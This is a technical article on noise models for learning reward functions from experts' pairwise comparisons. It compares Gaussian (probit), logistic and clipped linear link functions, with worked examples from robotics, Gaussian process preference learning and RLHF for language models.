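# Noise models for learning rewards from experts' pairwise comparisons

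## What a noise model does when rewards are learned from choices

Reward learning from pairwise comparisons is a way to work out what a person wants from a machine. The person, usually an expert in the task, sees two options at a time, such as two robot movements or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. From these choices a program estimates a reward function (or utility), which gives every option a score for the machine to try to maximise. Because experts sometimes pick the worse option, the program also needs a noise model, which is an assumption about how likely they are to do so in a given comparison.

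Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, ran into the problem while teaching an e-puck, a small robot with a camera, to drive up to a second robot that stood still with its lights on. They acted as the experts themselves. After the e-puck had demonstrated a behaviour for 80 time steps, the expert activated its front sensors if the behaviour was better than the best one so far, or its back sensors if it was worse, and returned the robot to its starting position. In all five runs the robot had learned to reach the goal after five answers. In one run, though, the third answer was wrong, because the expert preferred a demonstration in which the robot had spent much less time at the goal. The estimated reward for having nothing in sight rose above the reward for every other state, and the robot went astray, but it recovered after the next answer.

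### From scores to probabilities

The e-puck's program sorted camera images into 16 states: 15 combinations of distance and direction to the target, and one for an empty view. It described a trajectory by a vector u of 16 numbers, which recorded how much time the robot had spent in each state, with early steps counting for more. The reward was linear in these features:

reward(u) = w·u = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w₁₆u₁₆

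Each weight is the value of being in one state, and learning the reward means estimating w. Linear rewards were the most common choice in the work reviewed in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017). Newer systems often use neural networks, but the noise model has the same role in both.

For two trajectories u and u′, the margin is the difference between their rewards, z = w·(u − u′). A positive margin means the first trajectory is better. The expert chooses the first trajectory with probability F(z), where F is the link function. If experts never erred, F would be a step, equal to 1 for every positive margin and 0 for every negative one. The noise models in use replace the step with a gradual rise, which is an S-shaped curve in the Gaussian and logistic models and a straight ramp in the clipped linear model.

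Now write each comparison with the chosen option first, so that zᵢ(w) is the margin by which the weights w favour what the expert picked in comparison i. The likelihood of w is the probability that it gives to all n answers together:

L(w) = F(z₁(w)) · F(z₂(w)) · … · F(zₙ(w))

Multiplying the terms assumes that, for a fixed w, errors are independent of one another. A program can look for the w with the highest likelihood, or it can start from a prior p(w), the plausibility of each w before any answers came in, and compute the posterior, which is proportional to p(w)·L(w). Akrour and colleagues computed the posterior for the e-puck, using a uniform prior over weight vectors of length one. Wirth and colleagues describe maximising the likelihood as the more optimistic approach, since it ignores the remaining uncertainty in the estimate.

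### What a single wrong answer does

Suppose the expert sees the same two trajectories twice and gives opposite answers. With the step function, any w that favours one trajectory scores 1 on one answer and 0 on the other, so the product is 0. The only exceptions are weights that rate the two trajectories exactly equal, and these have probability zero under a prior like the e-puck's. A cycle has the same effect. If the expert prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three margins add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive, and the product is 0 for every reward function that ranks the options. Wirth and colleagues expect such contradictions wherever the expert can err, so a learning program must be able to handle them.

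With a gentler link function, the repeated pair contributes F(z)·(1 − F(z)) to the likelihood. This is 0.25 for weights that give the trajectories equal reward and 0.09 for weights under which the expert picks the better one nine times in ten. The contradiction is now evidence that the two trajectories are about equally good.

Under the step function, the first wrong answer reduces the probability of the true w to zero, and no number of correct answers can raise it again. This happens even if the wrong answer doesn't contradict any other answer. The program may then continue for a long time with a different w that fits all the answers, so the error can go unnoticed.

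Suppose the true weights give the better option a 0.9 chance of winning each of ten comparisons, and the expert gets nine right. The likelihood of the true weights is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. A rival w that also gives its preferred option a 0.9 chance each time, but disagrees with four of the ten answers, has a likelihood of 0.9⁶ × 0.1⁴, which is 729 times smaller. The step function would have given both zero. But because of the expert's mistake, a rival that fits all ten answers has a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰, nine times that of the true weights. If the expert then correctly answers a comparison on which this rival and the true weights disagree, their likelihoods become equal, and a second such answer puts the true weights ahead. The e-puck's quick recovery is consistent with this, although one run is weak evidence of how quickly a robot usually recovers.

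The same point appears in the loss functions that programs minimise. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, which is a sum of terms −log F(zᵢ). For a step function, each term is either zero or infinite. Wirth and colleagues make a similar complaint about losses that only record whether an answer fits. They say these losses are hard to optimise and don't measure how badly a reward function violates a preference, so a program cannot weigh that violation against its success on another preference.

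### What the models have in common

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two minimal conditions for a link function F. First, F must never decrease as the margin z grows, so that a greater advantage never makes an option less likely to win. Second, F(−z) must equal 1 − F(z), so that an option's chance of winning doesn't depend on whether it is shown first or second. The second condition also fixes F(0) at 1/2, which means the expert is equally likely to choose either of two equally good options.

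Many functions meet these conditions, including the cumulative distribution function of any symmetric continuous random variable. *POLAR* (2022), a collection of preference-learning algorithms for robots, allows any increasing link function and adds a scale parameter that sets how noisy the answers are. Most noise models have such a parameter, which determines how large a margin must be before errors become rare.

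All the models also assume that only the margin matters. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same constant to every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so comparisons identify only differences between rewards, never their absolute levels. The assumption is also a fairly strong claim about people, and human choices violate some of its implications. It implies that an expert errs exactly as often when comparing two superb performances as when comparing two dreadful ones with the same margin between them, and that the expert's mood, the time of day and the options seen a minute earlier make no difference.

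### Where the errors come from

The link function describes near-ties best. When two options are almost equally good, a small misjudgement can reverse the choice. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, expect such errors mostly towards the end of training, when nearly everything the program shows is good. They expect a different problem at the beginning, when all the options look equally irrelevant. The user gets little in return for the effort of choosing and starts to answer inconsistently, which makes the program's next suggestions worse.

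A model based on the margin only partly accounts for that loss of interest. If both behaviours are equally useless, the margin is near zero and the model correctly predicts a random choice. But if one is clearly less bad and the expert has stopped caring, the margin is large and the model wrongly predicts a reliable answer.

Slips, such as pressing the wrong button or looking away at a key moment, depend even less on the margin. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Christiano and colleagues, in their 2017 work on learning rewards with neural networks, allowed for slips by assuming that 10% of answers are random.

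The standards behind the answers can also change during a run. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues mention users who change their minds or come to understand the task differently. They add that several people may take turns answering. Crowdsourced labels normally come from several people, who may disagree. A program can learn a separate reward function for each person, but Kaufmann and colleagues find that it is more common to fit one function to the whole group, which treats real differences in taste as error.

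The error rate also depends on what the program shows the expert. In a simulated grid world, Akrour and colleagues kept the reliability of an artificial expert fixed and varied how reliable the robot assumed it to be. The expert made more mistakes when the robot assumed lower reliability, because the robot then learned more slowly and kept posing less relevant comparisons, which were harder to get right.

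No noise model of this type can detect errors that are consistent with each other. Akrour and colleagues distinguish competence, where the choices fit the user's goal, from consistency, where the choices fit each other, and note that the program cannot tell the two apart. If an expert wanted a safe robot arm but always picked the faster movement, the answers would be perfectly consistent, and the program would assign high confidence to the wrong reward function.

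### From handwriting to language models

The mathematics is much older than its use in robotics. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment* as a way to put qualities such as the excellence of handwriting on a scale. He supposed that each specimen sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer, the nature of which he left open, and that this process varies from one occasion to the next, so the worse specimen sometimes makes the better impression. If the variation is Gaussian, the result is what is now called the probit model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented the logistic model in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived a more general choice rule from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. For pairs, his rule reduces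 to Bradley and Terry's. Bradley's review *Paired Comparisons* singles out food technology, marketing research and sport among the early uses.

Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning, the training of agents from comparisons, to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. One early system, the 2012 direct predecessor of the e-puck system, had no noise model and assumed that the expert's judgements were correct. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined the logistic model with deep neural networks, which made far more complicated reward functions possible but required many more comparisons.

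Researchers next applied this approach to language models. In the standard procedure, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model is then trained against that reward model. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer. In its simplest form, the calculation is the same as for the e-puck, with a reward that is linear in a feature vector. The features come from the language model, and LLaMA 7B provides 4,096 instead of 16.

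Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its standard loss is based on the logistic noise model, so anyone who uses that loss is also choosing that noise model.

### Three demands on a noise model

People choose a noise model partly for ease of computation, and which model is easier depends on the algorithm. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the logistic model's popularity partly to its closed form, which gives simple gradients. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) instead uses the Gaussian model, because its method can then predict the next answer without the further approximation that the logistic model would need.

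A noise model should let the program learn despite bad answers, but not every noise model does. The clipped linear model treats errors as impossible once the margin passes a cut-off, as the step function does at any margin. Akrour and colleagues warn that if the cut-off is fixed, one abnormally large mistake can keep the program from identifying a reward function that fits all the other answers. They let the cut-off vary from answer to answer, and accept that this more cautious model may learn more slowly.

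Finally, the noise model should match how people err. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) calls the choice of model "essentially an empirical question" and then adopts Luce's rule as a reasonable hypothesis. One of its simulations uses the same rule to generate the answers to 32,768 comparisons. Such a simulation can show how well learning works when the noise model is right, but not whether people choose according to Luce's rule.

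All three demands are hard to satisfy at once, particularly with little data. A realistic model might need separate parameters for slips, for each expert's reliability and for drifting standards. In robotics, Akrour and his co-authors expect a few dozen answers in total, which have to determine the reward function as well as any noise parameters.

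## Gaussian and logistic noise

The probit and logistic models each have only one noise parameter, which helps when experts have given few answers. Both models assume that an expert perceives each option's reward as its true value plus a random error, and picks the option with the higher perceived reward. They differ only in the distribution of that error.

### Gaussian errors

Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards of the two options, and let e₁ and e₂ be independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and variance σ². The expert chooses the first option when

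r₁ + e₁ > r₂ + e₂

which is the same as

e₂ − e₁ < r₁ − r₂ = z

Subtracting one independent Gaussian variable from another gives a third. The means subtract and the variances add, so e₂ − e₁ has mean zero, variance 2σ² and standard deviation s = √2·σ. Dividing by s turns it into a standard Gaussian variable, and Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable falls below x. Therefore

P(first option chosen) = Φ(z/(√2·σ)) = Φ(z/s)

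If σ is 1 and the first option is better by 2, the expert picks it with probability Φ(1.41), or about 92%.

Papers differ on where they put the noise. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) and *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) add an error to each option, as above. Others add a single error to the comparison and write Φ(z/σ), without the √2. Copying a value of σ from one kind of paper into the other kind's formula makes the noise level wrong by a factor of √2 (about 1.41).

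The formula depends only on the ratio z/s, so doubling every reward and doubling s changes nothing. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* therefore fixes σ² at 0.5, so that s = 1, and lets the overall size of the rewards vary. As s shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the step function of an expert who never errs. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, prove this limit and take it to justify using the probit model even for people whose preferences are known to be consistent.

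The usual argument for a Gaussian error is that the sum of many small, independent influences is approximately Gaussian. The derivation does not require a Gaussian, however, and Chu and Ghahramani note in a footnote that any other distribution would work in principle.

### Gumbel errors

The logistic model follows from the same steps if the errors have a Gumbel distribution. Statisticians use this distribution to model the largest of many random values, such as the highest water level in a year. It has a long right tail, and its cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−e/β)), where β sets the spread.

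Take β = 1 first. For a given e₁, the first option wins if e₂ is less than e₁ + z, which has probability exp(−exp(−(e₁ + z))). The overall probability is the average of this over all values of e₁, weighted by the Gumbel density exp(−e₁)·exp(−exp(−e₁)). Substituting t = exp(−e₁) makes the integral easy:

P(first option chosen) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t)·exp(−t·exp(−z)) dt = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t·(1 + exp(−z))) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

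For other values of β, z/β replaces z. The curve is symmetric even though the Gumbel distribution is skewed, because e₁ and e₂ are skewed in the same way and subtracting one from the other cancels the skew.

The Gumbel distribution, which is used to model annual floods, is an odd choice for modeling a person's impressions of robot movements. Its appeal is that it gives a logistic formula for the choice probabilities, which can be computed without an integral. Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, without mentioning noise.

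### How far apart the curves are

Comparing the two models requires a common scale. Setting the logistic curve's slope to 1.702, which gives 1/(1 + exp(−1.702·z/s)), minimizes its largest gap from Φ(z/s). In the table below, an error means choosing the worse option.

| Margin z/s | Better option chosen, Gaussian | Better option chosen, logistic | Errors per million, Gaussian | Errors per million, logistic |
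|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.701 | 308,500 | 299,200 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.846 | 158,700 | 154,200 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.968 | 22,750 | 32,170 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.9940 | 1,350 | 6,020 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 0.9989 | 32 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.9998 | 0.3 | 200 |

The gap between the two curves is always less than 0.01. The curves meet at a margin of zero, where the logistic curve is slightly steeper. The logistic curve is therefore higher at small positive margins, by at most 0.0095, when z/s is about 0.57. The curves cross again at about 1.21. Beyond that the Gaussian curve is higher, by at most 0.0094 at about 2.04, and the gap then shrinks toward zero. The same pattern holds at negative margins with the curves swapped. The choice of slope matters, because giving the two error distributions equal variance leads to a slope of 1.814 and more than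 doubles the largest gap, to 0.023.

A gap of less than 0.01 is small relative to a choice probability of 0.7 but very large relative to an error rate of 0.00003. At a margin of 4s, the logistic model predicts 35 times as many errors as the Gaussian, and at 5s about 700 times as many. At wide margins, the logistic error rate falls by a factor of about 5.5 for each additional s. The Gaussian error rate falls faster, by a factor of 17 between 2s and 3s, 43 between 3s and 4s, and 110 between 4s and 5s.

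The models also differ slightly in their predictions for chains of comparisons, and no choice of scale can remove this difference. Suppose A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C equally often. The Gaussian model predicts that A beats C 97.7% of the time, and the logistic model predicts 96.6%. Detecting a difference this small takes a lot of data on clear-cut comparisons.

Because its tails are lighter, the Gaussian model penalizes unlikely answers more heavily. If the expert's answer contradicts a margin of 4s, the negative log-likelihood is 10.4 under the Gaussian model and 6.8 under the logistic. At 8s, the values are 35 and 13.6, respectively. The Gaussian penalty grows roughly with the square of the margin and the logistic penalty grows linearly, so one careless answer about an obvious pair can distort a Gaussian fit more than a logistic one.

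### What makes the Gaussian form convenient

Both curves are log-concave. For the Gaussian, let t = z/s and h = φ(t)/Φ(t), where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The loss −log Φ(t) has second derivative h·(h + t). The factor h is always positive. A standard Gaussian variable restricted to values below t has mean −h, which must be less than t, so h + t is positive too. The loss is therefore convex in t. If the margins are linear in the parameters being estimated, the sum of the losses over many answers is convex in those parameters, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

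Chu and Ghahramani use this property to prove that their fitting problem is convex. The logistic loss also has a positive second derivative, F·(1 − F), so the property is not a reason to prefer the Gaussian to the logistic.

The property that does set the Gaussian apart concerns uncertainty. After some answers, a program may have a belief about the margin between two options rather than a single estimate. Suppose this belief is Gaussian, with mean m and variance v. To predict the expert's next choice, the program should average Φ(z/s) over all the margins it considers possible. The answer is exact:

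average of Φ(z/s) = Φ(m/√(s² + v))

The proof reuses the earlier derivation. Φ(z/s) is the probability that a Gaussian error e, with mean zero and standard deviation s, is less than z. If z is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, and is independent of e, then e − z is Gaussian with mean −m and variance s² + v. The formula gives the probability that e − z is negative. The program's uncertainty about the reward therefore has the same effect as additional noise.

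With s = 1 and m = 2, a program that is certain of the margin (v = 0) predicts that the expert will choose the better option with probability Φ(2), about 98%. If v = 3, the probability drops to Φ(1), about 84%. A program that ignored v would be far too confident and would tend to skip questions it could still learn from.

The logistic curve has no exact counterpart, but the two curves differ by less than 0.01 at every margin, so their averages over any belief also differ by less than 0.01. A program with a logistic model of scale 1 can therefore use Φ(m/√(1.702² + v)) as a close approximation, except where it needs accurate probabilities for very rare errors.

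Gaussian noise helps more with the posterior. Benavoli and Azzimonti show that a Gaussian prior and a probit likelihood give a skew Gaussian posterior, a known distribution that resembles a Gaussian stretched to one side. No such expression is available for the posterior under a logistic likelihood.

### Gaussian process preference learning

The model that Chu and Ghahramani proposed in 2005 combines these properties. It represents the reward with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, rather than as a linear function of some features. The process assumes that the rewards of any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian, with correlations given by a kernel, a function that measures how similar two options are. Their basic kernel is exp(−κd²/2), where d is the distance between the two options' feature vectors and κ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Options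 with similar features then get similar rewards, but the reward function can otherwise take almost any smooth shape.

This flexibility can be necessary, for example when modelling a person's preferred room temperature. Benavoli and Azzimonti imagine a woman whose reward peaks at three different temperatures, one each for exercising, working and relaxing at home. A reward that is linear in temperature can only rise or fall throughout, so it cannot fit her choices under any noise model.

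Chu and Ghahramani's method goes through the following steps.

1. The prior gives the rewards r of the n options a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which the kernel supplies.
2. Each answer multiplies this by a factor Φ(zₖ/s), where zₖ is the margin in favour of the chosen option.
3. The program finds the most probable rewards by minimising −Σₖ log Φ(zₖ/s) + ½·rᵀΣ⁻¹r. The first term penalises a poor fit to the answers, the second penalises rewards that the prior considers implausible, and both are convex.
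4. It approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on these rewards.
5. For a new pair, it works out the mean and variance of the margin and applies the averaging formula.

In the last step, the variance of the margin between options a and b is v = var(a) + var(b) − 2·cov(a, b). The covariance matters because the rewards at 20 °C and 21 °C can each be very uncertain even when they are probably close to each other. With a kernel that Benavoli and Azzimonti use for Alice, the prior standard deviation of the margin is 0.63 for these two temperatures, compared with 1.41 for 20 °C and 10 °C.

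The matrix calculations take time proportional to n³, where n is the number of distinct options. More comparisons among the same options therefore add little computing time, but a large pool of options requires a lot.

Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated 19 answers from Alice's reward with a small amount of probit noise. Two were wrong, ranking 15 °C and 21 °C above 19 °C. The model's prediction of whether Alice would prefer 20 °C to 18 °C, which appeared in none of the comparisons, was inconclusive. With 40 answers, the model correctly favoured 20 °C with probability close to 1. They report that the method also did well with four times as much noise. These tests were favourable to the method because the simulated answers always followed the noise model it assumed.

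The averaging formula in step 5 is exact for a Gaussian belief, but the true posterior is skewed, so step 4 introduces some error. Benavoli and Azzimonti warn that symmetric approximations to this posterior can be inaccurate, and they draw samples from the skew Gaussian instead.

### From material design to robot policies

Brochu and colleagues used Chu and Ghahramani's model to help people design the look of materials in computer graphics. The settings that control how a surface reflects light interact in ways that are hard to predict, so the program showed two rendered images at a time and asked which was closer to what the user wanted. In a study with 38 materials, users looked for one randomly selected target. They needed 18.4 rounds on average when the program picked images at random, and 8.6 when it picked those with the greatest expected improvement over the best so far. Each average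 comes from 50 trials. The study compared ways of selecting images, so it supports using the model to choose questions, but it did not test whether users' errors were Gaussian. Brochu and colleagues mention that the logistic curve could easily replace Φ.

In robotics and control, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, applied probit noise to a slightly different quantity. They wanted to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and assumed that the expert has a target policy with parameters θ* in mind. Shown two short trajectories from the same starting state, the expert prefers the one that looks more like what the target policy would do. To measure this, they add up the distances between states and between actions at each time step. The dissimilarity d(ξ, θ*) is the expected total distance between trajectory ξ and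 the trajectories that the target policy would produce. Their likelihood is

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = Φ((d(ξ₂, θ*) − d(ξ₁, θ*))/σᵣ)

Here σᵣ is the standard deviation of a single error added to the comparison as a whole. It corresponds to s rather than σ, so the formula has no √2. The experiments use σᵣ = 1.

One can treat −d as a reward and the numerator as a margin, but this margin is not linear in θ*, so the log-concavity of Φ no longer guarantees that the posterior has a single peak. Wilson and colleagues observed that the policies they sampled from the posterior often came from different peaks. They used this by asking about trajectories on which two sampled policies disagreed.

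They also used the noise model to set the threshold t for how much disagreement was enough, choosing t so that Φ(t/σᵣ) = 0.95. If one of the two policies were the target and always produced the same trajectory from a given start, the expert would pick that trajectory at least 95% of the time. The threshold makes the program avoid pairs that look almost alike, which a person would struggle to judge. In experiments on four benchmark tasks, the expert was itself a program that drew its answers from the assumed noise model.

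Gaussian noise also makes it simple to combine comparisons with numerical ratings. A rating is the reward plus a Gaussian error, and a comparison shows which of two such sums is larger, so both can help estimate the same reward function. Wirth and colleagues describe a 2015 method by Kupcsik and colleagues that accepts both. Using both improved performance in the reported experiments, although Wirth and colleagues think settling how best to combine them will take more trials with human subjects.

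### Why neural reward models use the logistic form

Most of what makes the Gaussian convenient does not apply to large reward models. The margin is a highly nonlinear function of a neural network's weights, so log-concavity no longer rules out local minima. Developers also usually train a network to a single set of weights, so there is no Gaussian belief to average over.

The logistic form is simpler to compute reliably at each training step. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the margin, and its derivative with respect to z is −(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the expert's choice. The gradient therefore favors a larger margin, with a magnitude of 0.12 when p is 0.88 and 0.88 when p is 0.12.

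The Gaussian derivative is −φ(t)/Φ(t), divided by s, and both φ and Φ become extremely small when an answer contradicts a wide margin. At t = −15, Φ is about 4 × 10⁻⁵¹. Single-precision arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the computed loss, −log Φ(t), is infinite, while the logistic loss at the same point is 25.5. This is a minor problem, because programmers can avoid it with a routine that computes log Φ directly.

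Gumbel errors also give a simple formula for choices among more than two options. If the expert picks the best of k options, the probability of choosing option i is exp(rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(rⱼ) over all k options, again with β = 1. This is the softmax function, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities for the next word. With Gaussian errors, the probabilities for three or more options have no such formula and generally require numerical integration.

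Habit probably plays a large part as well. Deep learning software comes with the logistic loss built in, and later projects tend to copy what worked in earlier ones. None of these reasons concerns how people make mistakes. That hardly matters for close comparisons, because the two curves nearly coincide there.

### One error per comparison or one per option

The derivation of Φ(z/s) does not specify when the errors occur. Benavoli and Azzimonti distinguish two situations that give the same formula for a single comparison.

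In one situation, the expert has trouble telling similar options apart. Luce suggested in 1956 that people state a preference only if the margin exceeds some threshold, the just noticeable difference. If they must answer anyway, they partly guess, and they make a new guess in each comparison. In the other situation, something shifts the value of each option before the comparisons begin, and the shift persists throughout. For Alice, drafts in the house might make 19 °C feel worse than it normally would. Every comparison involving 19 °C then has the same error.

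Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, had covered both situations with one probit formula. That works for one pair but not for several overlapping ones. Take three options, A, B and C, with exactly equal rewards:

| Answers | Fresh errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B, and A beats C | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B beats A, and A beats C | 1/4 | 1/6 |
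| A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A | 1/8 | 0 |

With fresh errors, each answer is an independent coin toss, so the probabilities multiply. With shared errors, A beats both B and C only if it has the largest of the three errors, which happens one time in three. If A beat B, A's error was likely high, which raises its chance of beating C from 1/2 to 2/3. More generally, the differences e_B − e_A and e_C − e_A have a correlation of 1/2 because both contain e_A. The likelihood of the two answers is then a joint probability for two correlated Gaussian variables rather than a product of two values of Φ.

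The last row shows a drawback of shared errors. If each option has one fixed value, with or without noise, the expert's answers follow a strict ranking and so can never form a cycle. The likelihood that Benavoli and Azzimonti give for shared errors is zero for any cycle, as is the step function's, although they write that noise on the options can make preferences inconsistent. Contradictory answers require some noise that changes between comparisons.

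Chu and Ghahramani derive their formula by adding noise to each option, but because they multiply the factors for all the answers, they in effect draw new errors for each answer. This agrees with Thurstone's original idea that an impression varies from one occasion to the next.

Treating a shared error as a series of fresh ones can make equally good options appear different. Suppose option A is no better than 20 others, but its shared error is one σ above average. It will beat about 84% of them, or 17 out of 20. If each answer were an independent coin toss, 17 or more wins would occur only about once in 800 sets of 20, so an analysis that assumes fresh errors would wrongly indicate that A is better. As A is compared with more new rivals, its estimated advantage settles near 1.41σ and the reported uncertainty shrinks.

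Benavoli and Azzimonti demonstrate the effect with Alice's temperatures. They gave each of the 16 temperatures from 10 to 25 °C one Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1, then generated 80 different comparisons from the noisy values, so each temperature's error affected ten comparisons on average. They fitted one model that allowed for shared errors and one that assumed fresh errors in each comparison. The second model fitted the noise as if it were part of Alice's taste. Its reward function was visibly wrong, and its uncertainty bands were too narrow. They used a single dataset, simulated to contain shared errors, and showed the result in two plots without measuring how far off the second model was. The result shows that wrongly assuming fresh errors can matter, but not how often people's errors are shared.

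How much the distinction matters in practice depends on how often options recur. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that the two models are equivalent if each option appears in only one comparison. Many collections of chatbot answers are close to this, since annotators compare two responses to a prompt and never see either response again. But if rankings of several answers are split into pairs, each answer appears in more than one comparison.

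The e-puck's expert compared each new behaviour with the best one so far, so one behaviour could be the benchmark for many comparisons. Because it became the benchmark by winning, the expert was more likely to have overrated it than an average behaviour. If her first impression of it persisted, it would bias all her later comparisons with it in the same direction.

Real experts probably make both kinds of error. Asking about the same pair twice helps to separate them, because only a fresh error can change the answer the second time.

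## The clipped linear model and its averaged form

Under Gaussian or logistic noise, an expert can get any comparison wrong, though mistakes become very rare once the better option is obvious. In the model that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag designed for the e-puck, the expert always picks the better option once the margin between the two options is large enough.

### A straight line with a cut-off

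The model in Akrour and colleagues has one parameter, a positive cut-off δ. The probability that the expert chooses the first option is

- 0 if z ≤ −δ
- (δ + z)/(2δ) if −δ < z < δ
- 1 if z ≥ δ

With δ = 0.4, the expert picks the better option 62.5% of the time at a margin of 0.1, 75% of the time at 0.2, and always at 0.4 or more.

The same curve results if the expert perceives the margin as z + e, where e is a single error on the whole comparison, uniformly distributed between −δ and δ. Unlike the error in the Gaussian model, e cannot be the difference between two independent errors with the same distribution, one on each option. The Fourier transform of such a difference's distribution is a squared magnitude, so it is never negative, but the transform of the uniform distribution is sin(δt)/(δt), which is negative for some t.

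The straight line also leads to strong predictions about chains of comparisons. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C equally often. Each margin is then 0.4δ, so the margin between A and C is 0.8δ and A should beat C 90% of the time. The Gaussian model predicts 85% and the logistic model 84%. If A beats B and B beats C at least 75% of the time, the clipped linear model predicts that A always beats C, and a single answer preferring C to A would refute that prediction.

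Akrour and colleagues find the parameter δ more intuitive than those of the usual models because it has the same unit as the reward. The Gaussian σ has that unit too, but δ also marks a definite limit, so a designer can set it by asking how much better an option must be before the expert could not miss it. This works only if something else fixes the scale of the rewards, since doubling both δ and every reward changes nothing. The e-puck's program fixes the scale by giving the weight vector length one. A neural reward model usually has no such constraint, and a cut-off of 0.4 would be meaningless without one.

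### Averaging over the cut-off

A designer who sets δ too low can rule out the true reward. If δ is 0.4 and the expert makes one mistake at a margin of 0.5, the true weights get a likelihood of zero, as they would under the step function. Akrour and colleagues therefore treat δ as unknown and assume it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and an upper bound M, which the designer still has to choose.

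An unknown cut-off δ can enter the likelihood in two ways. If the expert has the same hidden cut-off for every answer, the program should multiply the probabilities of all the answers for each possible δ and then average the products. If each answer has its own cut-off, the program should average each answer's probability over δ and then multiply the averages. Akrour and colleagues chose the second option, which leads to a simple formula.

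Take a margin z between 0 and M. For cut-offs from 0 to z, the margin is past the cut-off and the expert is certain to choose the first option. This part of the range contributes z to the integral. For cut-offs from z to M, the probability is 1/2 + z/(2δ), which contributes

∫ from z to M of (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ = (M − z)/2 + (z/2)·log(M/z)

where log is the natural logarithm. Adding the two parts and dividing by M, the length of the range, gives the averaged clipped linear model:

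F(z) = 1/2 + (z/(2M))·(1 + log(M/|z|))

The absolute value makes the formula work for negative margins too. At z = 0, F is 1/2. Margins above M count as M, so F is exactly 1 there, and margins below −M count as −M, so F is exactly 0.

Wirth and colleagues list the model in their survey as "integrated piecewise" and omit the division by M. Their expression is therefore not a probability, but the missing factor is the same for every reward function, so it does not affect the posterior.

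The table compares the averaged curve for M = 1 with a clipped linear curve and a Gaussian curve. The clipped linear curve has δ = 0.5, the average cut-off. The Gaussian curve has scale s = 0.29, which brings it about as close to the averaged curve as possible.

| Margin z | Clipped linear, δ = 0.5 | Averaged, M = 1 | Gaussian, s = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.665 | 0.635 |
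| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.798 | 0.806 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.958 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.983 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9997 |

Akrour and colleagues call their curve very similar to the Gaussian one. The two curves differ most, by about 0.035, at margins a little below half of M. They are therefore similar, but less so than the Gaussian and logistic curves, which always differ by less than 0.01.

### One hidden cut-off or a fresh one each time

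Akrour and colleagues don't quantify how much a fresh cut-off improves robustness or slows learning, but a small calculation shows that both effects can be large.

Suppose the expert gives ten answers. According to the true reward function, nine are right by a margin of 0.1M and one is wrong by 0.5M. A rival reward function agrees with all ten, each by 0.1M. If the cut-off δ is drawn afresh for each answer, the rival's likelihood is about 9 times that of the true function. If all ten answers share one hidden cut-off, it is about 300 times as high. Under the true function, the mistake is possible only if δ is between 0.5M and M. With a cut-off that large, the expert would do little better than chance on comparisons with a margin of 0.1M, so the nine correct answers hardly count in the true function's favour. Under the rival, there are no mistakes, so δ could be 0.1M or less, which would make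 all ten answers certain.

Suppose all ten answers are right by 0.1M, and the rival disagrees with one of them by 0.1M. With one hidden cut-off, the true function is about 20 times as likely as the rival, because ten consistent answers suggest that δ is small and that the expert would not have made even this minor mistake. With fresh cut-offs, the true function is only twice as likely, because the other nine answers have no bearing on how reliable the disputed one was.

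The second example also shows that the program cannot learn how careful the expert is as long as M is fixed and each answer has a new δ. It applies the same curve to the hundredth answer as to the first, and the answers change only its estimate of the reward. Akrour and colleagues nevertheless describe their robot as gradually modelling the expert's competence.

Akrour and colleagues also prefer fresh cut-offs because users may change their minds during a run. This is at best a partial remedy, because the formula still uses one w for all of a user's answers, even though her weights change when she changes her mind. Fresh cut-offs only reduce the penalty for answers that contradict that w.

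### Properties of the averaged curve

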